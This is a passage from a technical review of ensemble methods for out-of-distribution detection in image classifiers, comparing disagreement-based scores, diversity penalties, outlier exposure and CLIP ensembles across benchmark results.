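Detection got worse as the members shared more weights, as the disagreement view predicts. But both weight-sharing ensembles did worse than one network, probably because the benchmark scores ensembles by their disagreement alone. Ten identical copies of a good classifier would have a mutual information (MI) of zero on every input and therefore an AUROC of 50%, although their averaged confidence would detect OoD inputs as well as one copy does. The results show that disagreement is a poor score when members are not independent, but not how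 much it contributes when an ensemble is scored by its confidence.

### Restoring disagreement in a shared network

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* increases the disagreement between members that share a network. It freezes a trained network and puts several classification heads on its features. Trained in the ordinary way, such heads tend to converge on the same predictions. One remedy is to push the heads' weight vectors towards right angles, but different weights can still produce similar predictions. The paper therefore proposes a penalty on what the heads compute. Each head turns the shared features into $D$ numbers before it produces logits. With the centred numbers from all $K$ heads and $N$ images collected in a matrix $Z$, the penalty is

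$$\Omega(Z) = \frac{1}{KD}\left\lVert \frac{1}{N} Z^\top Z - I \right\rVert_F^2$$

It is zero when each of these numbers has a variance of one and no two are correlated, which is impossible if two heads compute the same thing.

In one test, a small convolutional network learned five CIFAR-10 classes. The other five classes were the near-OoD inputs, and SVHN house numbers were the far-OoD inputs. The ensembles had ten heads or ten networks and used MI as the OoD score.

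| Model | Variance between members on ID inputs | Near-OoD | Far-OoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, confidence | – | 62.3% | 72.3% |
| Heads with orthogonal weights | 0.00005 | 64.4% | 67.9% |
| Heads with the covariance penalty | 0.0093 | 59.1% | 60.5% |
| Ten separate networks | 0.0221 | 66.6% | 67.2% |

The covariance penalty raised the variance about 170-fold, but detection got worse on both kinds of OoD input. Separate networks disagreed even more, but they beat the nearly identical heads by only two points on near-OoD inputs and did no better on SVHN. The variance in the table measures disagreement about familiar images, and that disagreement makes those images look more unusual when MI is the score.

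The penalty was more useful on a ResNet-18 with 94% accuracy on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. These ensembles had 32 heads.

| Score on the same frozen network | Near-OoD | Far-OoD |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the network itself | 85.9% | 90.9% |
| MI, two-layer heads without a penalty | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| MI, one-layer heads with orthogonal weights | 84.3% | 89.2% |
| MI, two-layer heads with the covariance penalty | 85.8% | 91.2% |
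| Distance to the nearest training images | 88.7% | 93.4% |

With two-layer heads, the penalty raised the near-OoD AUROC by 13 points, so changing how much the heads disagree can change detection. But MI then only matched the network's own confidence without extra heads. A stronger penalty made the heads even more diverse but lowered the AUROCs to 76.5% and 83.3%.

The paper concludes that extra diversity improves detection only when the features are good. Its results support this, although the networks also differed in design and number of training classes. Features also mattered for these ensembles when the design stayed the same. The AUROC of the orthogonal heads on SVHN fell from 92.2% with an ordinary WideResNet to between 83.6% and 87.5% with one trained to resist adversarial attacks.

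### When house numbers looked more familiar than the training images

The same paper tested a related detector, orthonormal certificates, that uses no labels. The certificates are linear functions of the network's features, trained to output values near zero on training images while staying at right angles to one another. The score is the length of their combined output, $\lVert C^\top \varphi(x) \rVert$, where the columns of $C$ are the certificates and $\varphi(x)$ is the feature vector. A large score marks an input as OoD.

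On the small convolutional network, this score had an AUROC of only 22.3% on SVHN, so it usually ranked house numbers as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images. Disagreement could still help separate the two datasets on the same network, since ordinary classification heads scored by MI reached 69.7%.

Part of the problem is that a certificate's output can be large simply because the feature vector is long. Suppose ID features lie near the first axis and a certificate reads the second coordinate. An ID input at $(10, 0.5)$ scores 0.5 and an OoD input at $(0.3, 0.3)$ scores 0.3, although the OoD input should score higher. Dividing each score by the length of its feature vector changes the scores to 0.05 and 0.71, which corrects the order.

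This repair raised the near-OoD AUROC by 16 to 18 points on all four networks in the test. On far-OoD inputs it was less reliable:

| Network | Original score | Divided by length | Larger of the two, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 21.8% | 51.1% | 38.9% |
| WideResNet-10-4 | 79.4% | 30.0% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 67.7% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 80.6% | 92.2% | 91.2% |

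Replacing the small network with the more accurate WideResNet-10-4 also fixed the original score on SVHN. But on that network, feature length helped identify house numbers, so dividing by it reversed the ranking. The paper recommends the larger of the two scores as a safe default and says this choice never ranks OoD inputs as more familiar than in-distribution ones, but its own result of 38.9% for the small network contradicts this.

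### Training separate networks to differ

Dereka and colleagues kept the members as separate networks but trained them together to use different parts of the image. Their method, SDDE, computes a saliency map for each member, a grid showing which regions most increase the logit of the correct class. The loss adds the average similarity of these maps to the usual cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{CE}_m(x, y) + \lambda\,\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m<n} \cos\big(S_m(x), S_n(x)\big)$$

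$S_m$ is member $m$'s saliency map, and the cosine of two identical maps is 1. SDDE trains without OoD data. On CIFAR-10, it appeared to raise AUROC from 91.1% to 92.1% on near-OoD inputs and from 93.6% to 94.6% on far-OoD inputs. However, SDDE used the largest averaged logit as its score, while the ordinary ensembles used confidence. Dereka and colleagues also compared the two methods using the same score. Each cell gives near-OoD AUROC, then far-OoD AUROC, for five-member ensembles.

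| Training data | Ordinary, confidence | Ordinary, averaged logit | SDDE, averaged logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.5% / 98.3% | 93.5% / 99.3% | 96.2% / 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% / 93.6% | 91.7% / 94.4% | 91.9% / 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.6% / 80.6% | 83.4% / 82.0% | 83.7% / 82.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | 75.0% / 82.7% | 75.2% / 85.8% | 75.3% / 86.0% |

Except on MNIST, most of the improvement came from changing the score, and the new loss added less than half a point. Accuracy was 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 75.2% on ImageNet with either kind of training.

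SDDE is also a weak test of whether disagreement helps detection, because it hardly made the members' predictions more varied. On ImageNet, the correlation between members' predictions was 93.7% for the ordinary ensemble and 93.8% for SDDE. In the same experiments, Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP), which encourages members to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes, lowered the correlation to 80.9%. It also raised the members' average error from 25.4% to 34.6%, though the ensemble's accuracy stayed at about 75%. With the averaged logit as the score, ADP's near-OoD AUROC was 0.6 points higher than the ordinary ensemble's, and its far-OoD AUROC was 1.8 points lower. On CIFAR-10, ADP did slightly worse on both. More varied predictions did not reliably improve detection, at least when the individual members also became less accurate.

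### Members trained on different tasks

Another way to make networks differ is to give them different tasks. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble*, combined three networks trained on the same images with different objectives:

- Cross-entropy trains the network to predict each image's label.
- SimCLR uses no labels. It trains the network to give two altered copies of an image similar features, and different images different features.
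- SupCon does the same for classes, bringing together the features of images with the same label.

Xu and colleagues compared two networks by fitting a linear map from the first network's features to the second's, then checking whether each image's mapped features matched its features in the second network. Their index is 1 for a perfect match. Two cross-entropy networks from different random starts scored 0.86, while a cross-entropy network and a SupCon network scored 0.20.

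Fort and colleagues found that separately initialised networks make different predictions, but this result suggests that their features still contain much of the same information. That supports the conjecture that ensemble members mistake the same new classes for training classes.

The mixed ensemble averages the three networks' features and scores an input by its distance from nearby training images. None of the networks was trained on OoD data. The far-OoD column is the mean over SVHN, Textures and three sets of scene photographs.

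| Networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Near-OoD (CIFAR-100) | Far-OoD |
|---|---|---|
| One, cross-entropy | 88.7% | 94.2% |
| Three, cross-entropy | 89.2% | 94.6% |
| One, SupCon | 92.6% | 97.9% |
| Three, SupCon | 92.5% | 98.1% |
| One of each kind | 94.5% | 98.7% |

The mixed ensemble, which combined cross-entropy, SimCLR and SupCon networks, beat an ensemble of three cross-entropy networks by 5.3 points on near-OoD inputs. An ensemble of three SupCon networks beat the same baseline by 3.3 points, and a single SupCon network did just as well as three. Better features therefore account for most of the gain. The other 2.0 points came from mixing the tasks, even though the cross-entropy and SimCLR networks each detected near-OoD inputs less well than the SupCon network.

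This is good evidence that different members can help on near-OoD inputs. But the score measures distance in the averaged features and does not use disagreement between the members' predictions, so the networks probably helped by learning different features. The smaller far-OoD gain of 0.7 points could be due to chance. In a further test, two SupCon networks had a far-OoD AUROC of 97.1%, which was lower than with either one or three. Xu and colleagues do not report ID accuracy with these results, so the loss in accuracy is unclear.

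Changing the labels can also make members differ. Kardan, Sharma and Stanley (2021), in *Towards Consistent Predictive Confidence through Fitted Ensembles*, trained some members on merged classes. With classes A to D, for example, one member might separate {A, D} from {B, C} and another {A, B} from {C, D}, alongside an ordinary classifier. The ensemble's probability for A can be no higher than the lowest probability that any member gives to A or to a group containing it. If the ordinary classifier gives nearly all its probability to A, but the other two give nearly all of theirs to {A, D} and {C, D}, every class has an ensemble probability near zero and the detector flags the input.

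On ImageNet, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 37.7% for two ordinary networks to 83.0% for a fitted ensemble of three. It used no OoD training data and did not reduce accuracy (76.5% against 76.3%). However, two pretrained networks of different depths reached 97.3% on SVHN without merged classes. For near-OoD inputs, Kardan and colleagues report no AUROC and show only histograms of confidence, which favour their method.

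### Disagreement only away from the training data

*Perturb and Correct* aims to add disagreement on unfamiliar inputs without adding it on familiar ones. It builds an ensemble from one trained network:

1. Make a small random change to the weights of a hidden layer.
2. Refit the next layer by least squares so that its outputs on a sample of training images match those of the original network as closely as possible.
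3. Repeat with other random changes to create more members, then average their probabilities.

Suppose a hidden unit computes $\max(0, x)$, the next layer passes its value on, and all training inputs lie between 1 and 3. A random change turns the unit into $\max(0, x - 0.5)$, and a correction in the next layer adds 0.5 back. The two networks agree on all training inputs. They also agree at $x = 10$, where both output 10, but at $x = -2$ the original outputs 0 and the new member outputs 0.5.

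On CIFAR-10, the method scored each input by the entropy of the averaged prediction, a measure that can also be computed for a single network, and used no OoD data at any stage. The table compares it with a five-member deep ensemble and two approximations to Bayesian inference that need little compute. Last-layer Laplace puts a Gaussian distribution over the final layer's weights, while SWAG fits one to the weights from successive points in a single training run.

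| Method | Accuracy | Near-OoD | Far-OoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | 95.8% | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| SWAG | 95.4% | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| *Perturb and Correct* | 95.6% | 91.55% | 95.09% |
| Five separate networks | 96.6% | 91.10% | 94.63% |

*Perturb and Correct* slightly outperformed the deep ensemble in detection, but its accuracy was a percentage point lower. On near-OoD inputs, the improvement was clearer in FPR95, which was 33.1% against the deep ensemble's 40.4%. Building the members added at most about 100 seconds to the 8,010 seconds needed to train the original network. Predictions take as much computation as with an ordinary ensemble of the same size.

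So members don't need separate training to be useful for detection. The CIFAR-10 comparison leaves out the original network's entropy, though, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from the added disagreement. A test on ImageNet with a pretrained vision transformer compared the random changes with and without the correction, which limits their effect on familiar images. Without it, the changes gave AUROCs of 72.5% on near-OoD and 84.4% on far-OoD inputs, worse than the original network's confidence (73.5% and 86.0%). The correction raised the AUROCs to 76.5% and 87.9%.

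Even then, disagreement does not always rise on unfamiliar inputs. The paper also tested networks that predict the movements of simulated robots, using random actions as unfamiliar data. Detection was almost perfect for three of the robots, but the AUROC for a humanoid was only 34.3%.

Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OoD Detection*, used training to confine disagreement to unusual images. They worked with spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses and can save energy on suitable hardware. Each frozen network had five classification heads. During training, the heads learned to label clean satellite images correctly and to disagree about blurred ones:

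$$\mathcal{L} = \text{cross-entropy on clean images} - 0.3 \times \text{MI on blurred images}$$

The method blurred training images, so it needed no OoD data. Anumasa and colleagues chose blurring because it made five separately trained networks disagree while leaving the broad layout of a scene visible. The table gives AUROCs for MI on two sets of satellite images. The near set contains land types that overlap in meaning with the training classes, so some of its images may show a covariate shift rather than a new class.

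| Network design | Ensemble | Accuracy | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikformer | Three networks, ordinary heads | 98.4% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| Spikformer | Three networks, heads trained to disagree | 98.3% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Spikformer | Five separate networks | 98.4% | 90.5% | 93.7% |
| ResNet19 | Three networks, ordinary heads | 98.5% | 89.7% | 95.6% |
| ResNet19 | Three networks, heads trained to disagree | 98.5% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
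| ResNet19 | Five separate networks | 98.6% | 90.4% | 96.1% |

Both kinds of head used the same frozen features, so the improvement over ordinary heads came from how the heads were trained. The improvement was about as large on the near set as on the far set, at roughly two points for Spikformer and less than one for ResNet19. The FPR95 results were less favourable. On the near set, training ResNet19's heads to disagree raised FPR95 from 36.0% to 39.5%, compared with 31.2% for five separate networks.

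An ensemble of Bayesian networks adds variation without limiting it to unfamiliar inputs. Each member is a distribution of weights around one trained solution, and the prediction averages samples from all of these distributions. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* finds that such ensembles are generally better at OoD detection than ordinary deep ensembles, though they perform worse on familiar inputs. This suggests that added variation can help detection even when it isn't targeted.

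### How much extra data changes the comparison

Some methods also use additional data to control where members disagree. Anumasa and colleagues cite work by Ţifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022) and by Pagliardini and colleagues (2023) that trains members to agree on ID data and disagree on an auxiliary set of OoD inputs. The auxiliary inputs don't need labels, but members still learn from them which kinds of input to treat as unfamiliar. An ordinary ensemble is trained without this information, so outperforming one does not show that disagreement is the best way to use it. A single network trained on the same data is a fairer baseline.

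Dereka and colleagues ran such a comparison with outlier exposure, which trains a network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on auxiliary OoD images and does not require ensemble members to disagree. Each table cell gives the near-OoD AUROC, followed by the far-OoD AUROC.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Five networks, no OoD data | 91.1% / 93.6% | 82.6% / 80.6% |
| One network, outlier exposure | 94.8% / 96.0% | 88.3% / 81.4% |
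| Five networks, outlier exposure | 96.2% / 97.5% | 89.6% / 84.5% |
| Five SDDE networks, outlier exposure | 96.2% / 97.6% | 89.7% / 85.5% |

A single network trained with outlier exposure beat an ensemble of five trained without it by 3.7 points on near-OoD inputs for CIFAR-10 and by 5.7 points for CIFAR-100. Averaging five networks trained with outlier exposure added another 1.4 and 1.3 points, but also training them to have different saliency maps made almost no further difference on near-OoD inputs. Outlier exposure lowered the ensemble's accuracy only slightly, from 96.1% to 95.8% on CIFAR-10. The benefit of outlier exposure may be smaller when the auxiliary images are less similar to the eventual OoD inputs, which Dereka and colleagues name as an open concern.

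The largest near-OoD gains in these experiments thus came from extra data and better features, both of which also improved single networks. Disagreement itself had a smaller effect. With features held fixed and no OoD data, training the spiking heads to disagree improved the near-set AUROC by one or two points. The corrected perturbations on ImageNet gained three points over the original network's confidence, although those two used different scores. Both methods limited disagreement on familiar images. When variety increased without this limit, as with ADP and the strongest covariance penalty, near-OoD detection changed little or got worse.

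## Whether the gain survives more data and larger models

In the experiments that best controlled disagreement among an ensemble's members, that disagreement improved detection by a few points, with training sets of a fixed size. Li and colleagues argue that even this benefit fades as the training set grows, because the members come to agree while unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. Their argument is partly right, but it relies on assumptions that deep networks may not meet, and measurements on larger networks do not show a general loss of detection.

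### Which known class, or none of them

A classifier's probabilities show how well each known class fits an input compared with the others, not whether any of them fits. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to tell CIFAR-10 cars from trucks and then tested it on dogs. It labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it labelled real trucks.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods also estimate epistemic uncertainty, usually by mutual information (MI). Li and colleagues consider the case of unlimited ID data, where the posterior over the weights narrows to a single setting and epistemic uncertainty falls to zero for every input. OoD inputs still exist in that case, so epistemic uncertainty cannot measure whether an input is OoD.

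In an illustrative experiment, one linear layer was trained to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K. A Laplace approximation gave a Gaussian posterior over the layer's weights. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and OoD detection got worse, approaching the performance of the single best weight setting.

The experiment confirms the prediction in a very simple case. All the classifiers in the posterior use the same frozen features and lie around one solution, so they can differ only a little when there is plenty of data. The members of a deep ensemble have different features and can reach different solutions. Li and colleagues did not test how the disagreement among such members changes with more data.

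### What the limit requires

Disagreement about an OoD input can vanish only if ID labels eventually settle the prediction for that input. A theorem by Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, helps to make this condition exact. Let $Y$ be the unknown label of a test input, $Y'$ the label of a new training input, $\Theta$ the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ the data so far. With an exact posterior, the new label lowers MI at the test input by an average of

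$$I(Y; \Theta \mid \mathcal{D}) - I(Y; \Theta \mid \mathcal{D}, Y') = I(Y; Y' \mid \mathcal{D})$$

The average is over the labels possible under the model. The right side measures how much the training label reveals about the test label. It is never negative, so more data cannot raise MI on average, as the theorem states. If the training label reveals nothing about the test label, the right side is zero and MI stays the same on average.

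This is the case at $(0, 6)$ for the earlier pair of linear classifiers, where the prediction depends only on the weight that the training data don't determine. If the prior treats the two weights as independent, even unlimited data won't change MI at that point.

Disagreement therefore vanishes everywhere only if the ID data determine one function over the whole input space. In principle they sometimes do, because two networks built from very smooth functions such as tanh must agree everywhere if they agree exactly throughout any small region of that space. But photographs probably fill only a thin part of pixel space, and trained networks agree on them only approximately, so the networks can still differ on other kinds of image, as de Mathelin and colleagues also argued.

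### Small disagreements can still rank inputs

Even if disagreement does shrink towards zero, detection need not fail, because AUROC depends on the order of the scores and not on their size. Take a linear layer with two classes and a Gaussian posterior, and suppose that the feature directions are uncorrelated. The variance of the log-odds at an input with features $\varphi(x)$ is then

$$v_n(x) = \sum_i \frac{\varphi_i(x)^2}{\lambda + n h_i}$$

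where $n$ is the number of training examples, $h_i$ is the average information that each one gives about direction $i$, and $\lambda$ is the precision of the prior. Let $\lambda = 1$. An ID input has a feature of 3 in a direction that the training data cover well ($h = 0.1$), and an OoD input has a feature of 3 in a direction that they barely cover ($h = 0.001$). The best weight setting gives both inputs log-odds of 4, or a confidence of 0.982. A standard approximation gives the confidence after averaging over the posterior.

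| Training examples | Variance, ID | Variance, OoD | Averaged confidence, ID | Averaged confidence, OoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 8.2 | 0.970 | 0.875 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.82 | 0.982 | 0.970 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00009 | 0.009 | 0.982 | 0.982 |

Both variances approach zero, as Li and colleagues predict. But the ratio of OoD to ID variance rises from 10 to 100, so MI would rank this pair correctly at every size of training set, and more clearly with more data. The difference in averaged confidence between the two inputs shrinks from 0.095 to about 0.0001, so the signal is lost in the far larger ordinary variation in confidence between photographs.

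Li and colleagues plot confidence in their Laplace experiment, and that choice may explain why detection fell to the level of a single classifier. Repeating the experiment with mutual information (MI) would show whether disagreement no longer helped detection or had only become too small to affect confidence. With real ensembles, though, random variation in training could easily hide differences this small.

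### The case for epistemic uncertainty

The best reply to the objection is that epistemic uncertainty, as measured by MI, distinguishes ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. A photograph that could show either a cat or a dog has high entropy however much training data there is. With enough data, though, every ensemble member should split its prediction between the two classes in the same way, so MI should be low. MI should stay higher on an unfamiliar input because the training data constrain predictions less there. On this account, label uncertainty misleads a detector based on entropy much more than one based on MI, and more ID data can improve the MI detector by lowering MI on familiar inputs.

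Fellaji and colleagues also defend mutual information (MI). They found that the MI of real ensembles often fell as networks grew, although it should rise because a larger model leaves more functions to choose from. They attribute the fall to poor approximation of the posterior rather than a flaw in MI. They propose a "conflictual loss" designed to keep epistemic uncertainty at its maximum when there are no data. They report that with this loss MI responds to data and model size as it should and OoD detection does not get worse, which is a weaker claim than that it improves.

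Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier provide some evidence that MI can be useful even when the posterior surrounds a single solution. They fitted a Laplace approximation to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Its MI had an AUROC of 84.5% on CIFAR-100, 86.3% on Places365 and 86.5% on SVHN, about the same as a deep ensemble's MI. They cite Li and colleagues as a reason not to treat MI's lead over other measures as universal, but do not try to refute their objection.

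The reply doesn't help when every function that fits the data gives an unfamiliar input the same label, as when all members label a dog as a cat. Real ensembles also separate ambiguity from ignorance less cleanly than the theory suggests. When Xia and Bouganis compared familiar images with images of new classes at equal average entropy, mutual information was about the same for both.

Still, the objection applies to far more than ensembles. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OoD depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OoD})/p(x \mid \text{ID})$, and ID data contain no information about the numerator. Even a perfect model of the ID data can therefore be a suboptimal detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OoD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring inputs by the true ID density ranks them by distance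 from zero and gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong density model centred far to the left ranks them from left to right and gives 92.1%.

Adding a class for "anything else" gives information about the numerator, but only for the kinds of input in that class. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network could then reject bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice. Their objection shows that no detector trained only on ID data is guaranteed to work. Experiments are still needed to find which imperfect score works best.

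### What happens as data and width increase

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied both the amount of training data and the network size. They trained ensembles of ten small fully connected networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and used MI to detect OoD inputs. In the ensembles trained on MNIST, more data lowered MI on familiar images, as expected, but so did wider layers. At every size, MI was still higher on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST than on the MNIST digits, but the gap was smaller in wide networks.

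When networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN's house numbers as OoD inputs, detection depended on both network width and the amount of training data. Wide networks detected OoD inputs well when trained on plenty of data, but did worse than chance when trained on little. Narrow networks trained on plenty of data also did worse than chance, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain.

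This is the most direct evidence against a simple reading of the limit argument, since disagreement between networks detected OoD inputs well even with a large training set. It covers only fully connected networks, which are weak image classifiers, and one OoD dataset. CIFAR-10 is also far from unlimited data.

An ensemble can have low mutual information (MI) even when it has learned little. In an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks, MI on familiar images rose as the training set grew to about a thousand images, then fell. With very few training images, MI was about the same for correct and incorrect predictions, so agreement between members gave little indication of whether a prediction was correct.

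Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reproduced the MNIST result and proposed an explanation. He suggests that a wide network already averages many internal predictions, so an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles. Large ensembles disagree little with one another, because each is close to the average over all possible members. If one groups an ensemble's members into smaller ensembles, its MI splits into two parts:

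$$\text{total MI} = \text{MI between groups} + \text{mean MI within groups}$$

As the groups grow, disagreement between the group averages shrinks and disagreement among members within each group increases. All of the disagreement can still be measured if the individual members' predictions are kept, but a detector that uses only the group averages misses the disagreement within groups.

Kirsch tested this on 24 WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10, divided into anything from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, MI between them fell sharply, but its AUROC on SVHN fell only modestly. By the variance formula for independent members, the expected variance between two groups of twelve is only 1/23 of that between 24 single networks. The ranking was therefore mostly preserved even with nearly all of the measured disagreement gone. Some of the drop in AUROC may come from comparing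 two predictions instead of 24, which makes the estimate noisier.

The fully connected networks trained on MNIST showed the same pattern. As they got wider, MI fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and so did the difference between the two. AUROC on Fashion-MNIST still improved slightly, whether Kirsch used MI or ensemble entropy. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore collapse without making detection worse, although a system that relies on a fixed MI threshold would need a new one.

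Kirsch also links the collapse to the theory of infinitely wide networks, though he calls the connection speculative. He writes that in this theory all random starts lead to the same function. This conflicts with the analysis of Kobayashi and colleagues, in which infinite width removes the differences between the networks' kernels but not the differences between their initial outputs. Kirsch's claim holds if the initial outputs are zero, as in the random-feature models of Dern and colleagues.

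To look for hidden disagreement, he extracted ten sub-networks from one wide MNIST network by training masks that kept different parts of its weights. The sub-networks had almost as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks. But because the masks were trained to differ, they may have created some of this diversity instead of uncovering it. The extracted ensemble's entropy was also worse than the original network's at detecting Fashion-MNIST.

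### Large pretrained networks

Li and colleagues measured single networks at larger scale. The biggest was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on internet images. The table gives FPR95, with ImageNet-1K as the familiar data and confidence as the score.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2% | 48.0% |

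Scale clearly helped, but the largest network still accepted about half of the OoD images. Part of the improvement may also come from the pretraining data. Li and colleagues found that, across 54 models, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved sharply when pretraining had included ImageNet-21K. The OoD images come from that collection, so only the final layer of such a network has not been trained on the "new" classes.

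These results don't show what ensembling would add to large networks, and neither does Li and colleagues' test on text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96.3% accurate on its own test data. When its confidence was used to detect unfamiliar inputs, the FPR95 was 82.6% on pairs made from Wikipedia questions (QNLI) and 95.6%, no better than chance, on sentence pairs about image captions (SNLI). But SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so the change is a covariate shift, and high confidence is appropriate wherever the model's answers are correct. Averaging several such models would make the score more useful only if they made different errors or disagreed more on the unfamiliar pairs, which a test of one model cannot show.

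The members of a large ensemble often start from the same pretrained weights, so they lack most of the variation in starting points that makes ordinary members disagree. When training changes only a linear layer and uses weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, so members trained for long enough all reach the same classifier, whatever the size of the dataset. Training all the weights allows more differences, but the members still start with the same features.

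Ensembles can still improve OoD detection when their networks start from the same pretrained weights, as the far-OoD gain of the *probly* benchmark's ImageNet ensemble showed. *COOkeD* includes ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks that probably also shared pretrained weights, since its single-network results match those of a fine-tuned ResNet-18. On a dataset of textures, the mean of near-OoD and far-OoD AUROC rose from 81.2% for one network to 83.3% for three. On a version of CIFAR-100 with about 40% of training labels wrong, it rose from 77.9% to 81.1%. Neither study compares these ensembles with ensembles of separately pretrained networks, so it is unknown how much sharing pretrained weights reduces the gain.

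### Averaging a classifier with CLIP

*COOkeD* mainly studies an ensemble whose members differ in much more than their random seed. It averages the class probabilities of three models:

- an ordinary classifier trained on the ID images
- a linear classifier trained on CLIP's frozen image features
- CLIP itself, which needs no ID training images and picks the class whose name, in a phrase such as "a photo of a cat", best matches the image

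The table gives AUROCs using confidence as the score throughout. The ordinary classifier is a fine-tuned ResNet-18.

| Familiar data | OoD inputs | Classifier | Linear layer on CLIP | CLIP alone | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 83.2% | 79.9% | 74.0% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (far) | 81.3% | 93.3% | 82.2% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO (near) | 77.7% | 76.9% | 75.1% | 82.2% |
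| ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist (far) | 87.1% | 89.1% | 88.5% | 93.0% |
| 23 texture classes | Other textures (near) | 71.5% | 80.7% | 59.6% | 77.7% |
| 23 texture classes | MNIST (far) | 86.7% | 96.4% | 86.0% | 97.3% |

On ImageNet-1K, the average scored 4.6 points higher than its best member on NINCO and 3.9 points higher on iNaturalist. The three models were about equally good there, which suggests that they made different errors. On the near-OoD textures, the average scored three points lower than the linear layer because CLIP alone was poor at telling the textures apart.

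The NINCO result does not carry over to all near-OoD inputs. On the full OpenOOD benchmark lists for ImageNet-1K, the three-model ensemble with a ResNet-50, scored by entropy, reached 76.3% on near-OoD and 93.5% on far-OoD inputs. The ResNet-50 alone, scored by confidence, reached 76.0% and 85.2%, so nearly all of the improvement was on far-OoD inputs. With a larger version of CLIP, the ensemble reached 81.7% and 95.2%. SCALE, which adjusts the internal activations of one ResNet-50, did about as well without CLIP, at 81.4% and 96.5%.

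On CIFAR-100, the gains were large for both near-OoD and far-OoD inputs. The ensemble with the smaller CLIP scored 85.4% on near-OoD and 89.5% on far-OoD, compared with 80.3% and 77.8% for a single ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

CLIP learned from a huge collection of captioned web images, which probably included many of the classes that count as OoD in these tests. Adding it to an ensemble is therefore as much like adding data as adding disagreement. This is a practical answer to the wrong-question objection, because CLIP has features it would never have learned from the ID labels alone.

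However, the averaged networks may not need different training data. For ImageNet-1K, a ResNet-50 averaged with a vision transformer trained on the same labelled images had a mean AUROC of 84.4% over near-OoD and far-OoD inputs. The same ResNet-50 averaged with CLIP reached 84.8%. CLIP's advantage was larger when the familiar test images also included corrupted and stylised pictures, with 70.8% against 67.8%. Adding CLIP also took much less compute, since it had already been trained.
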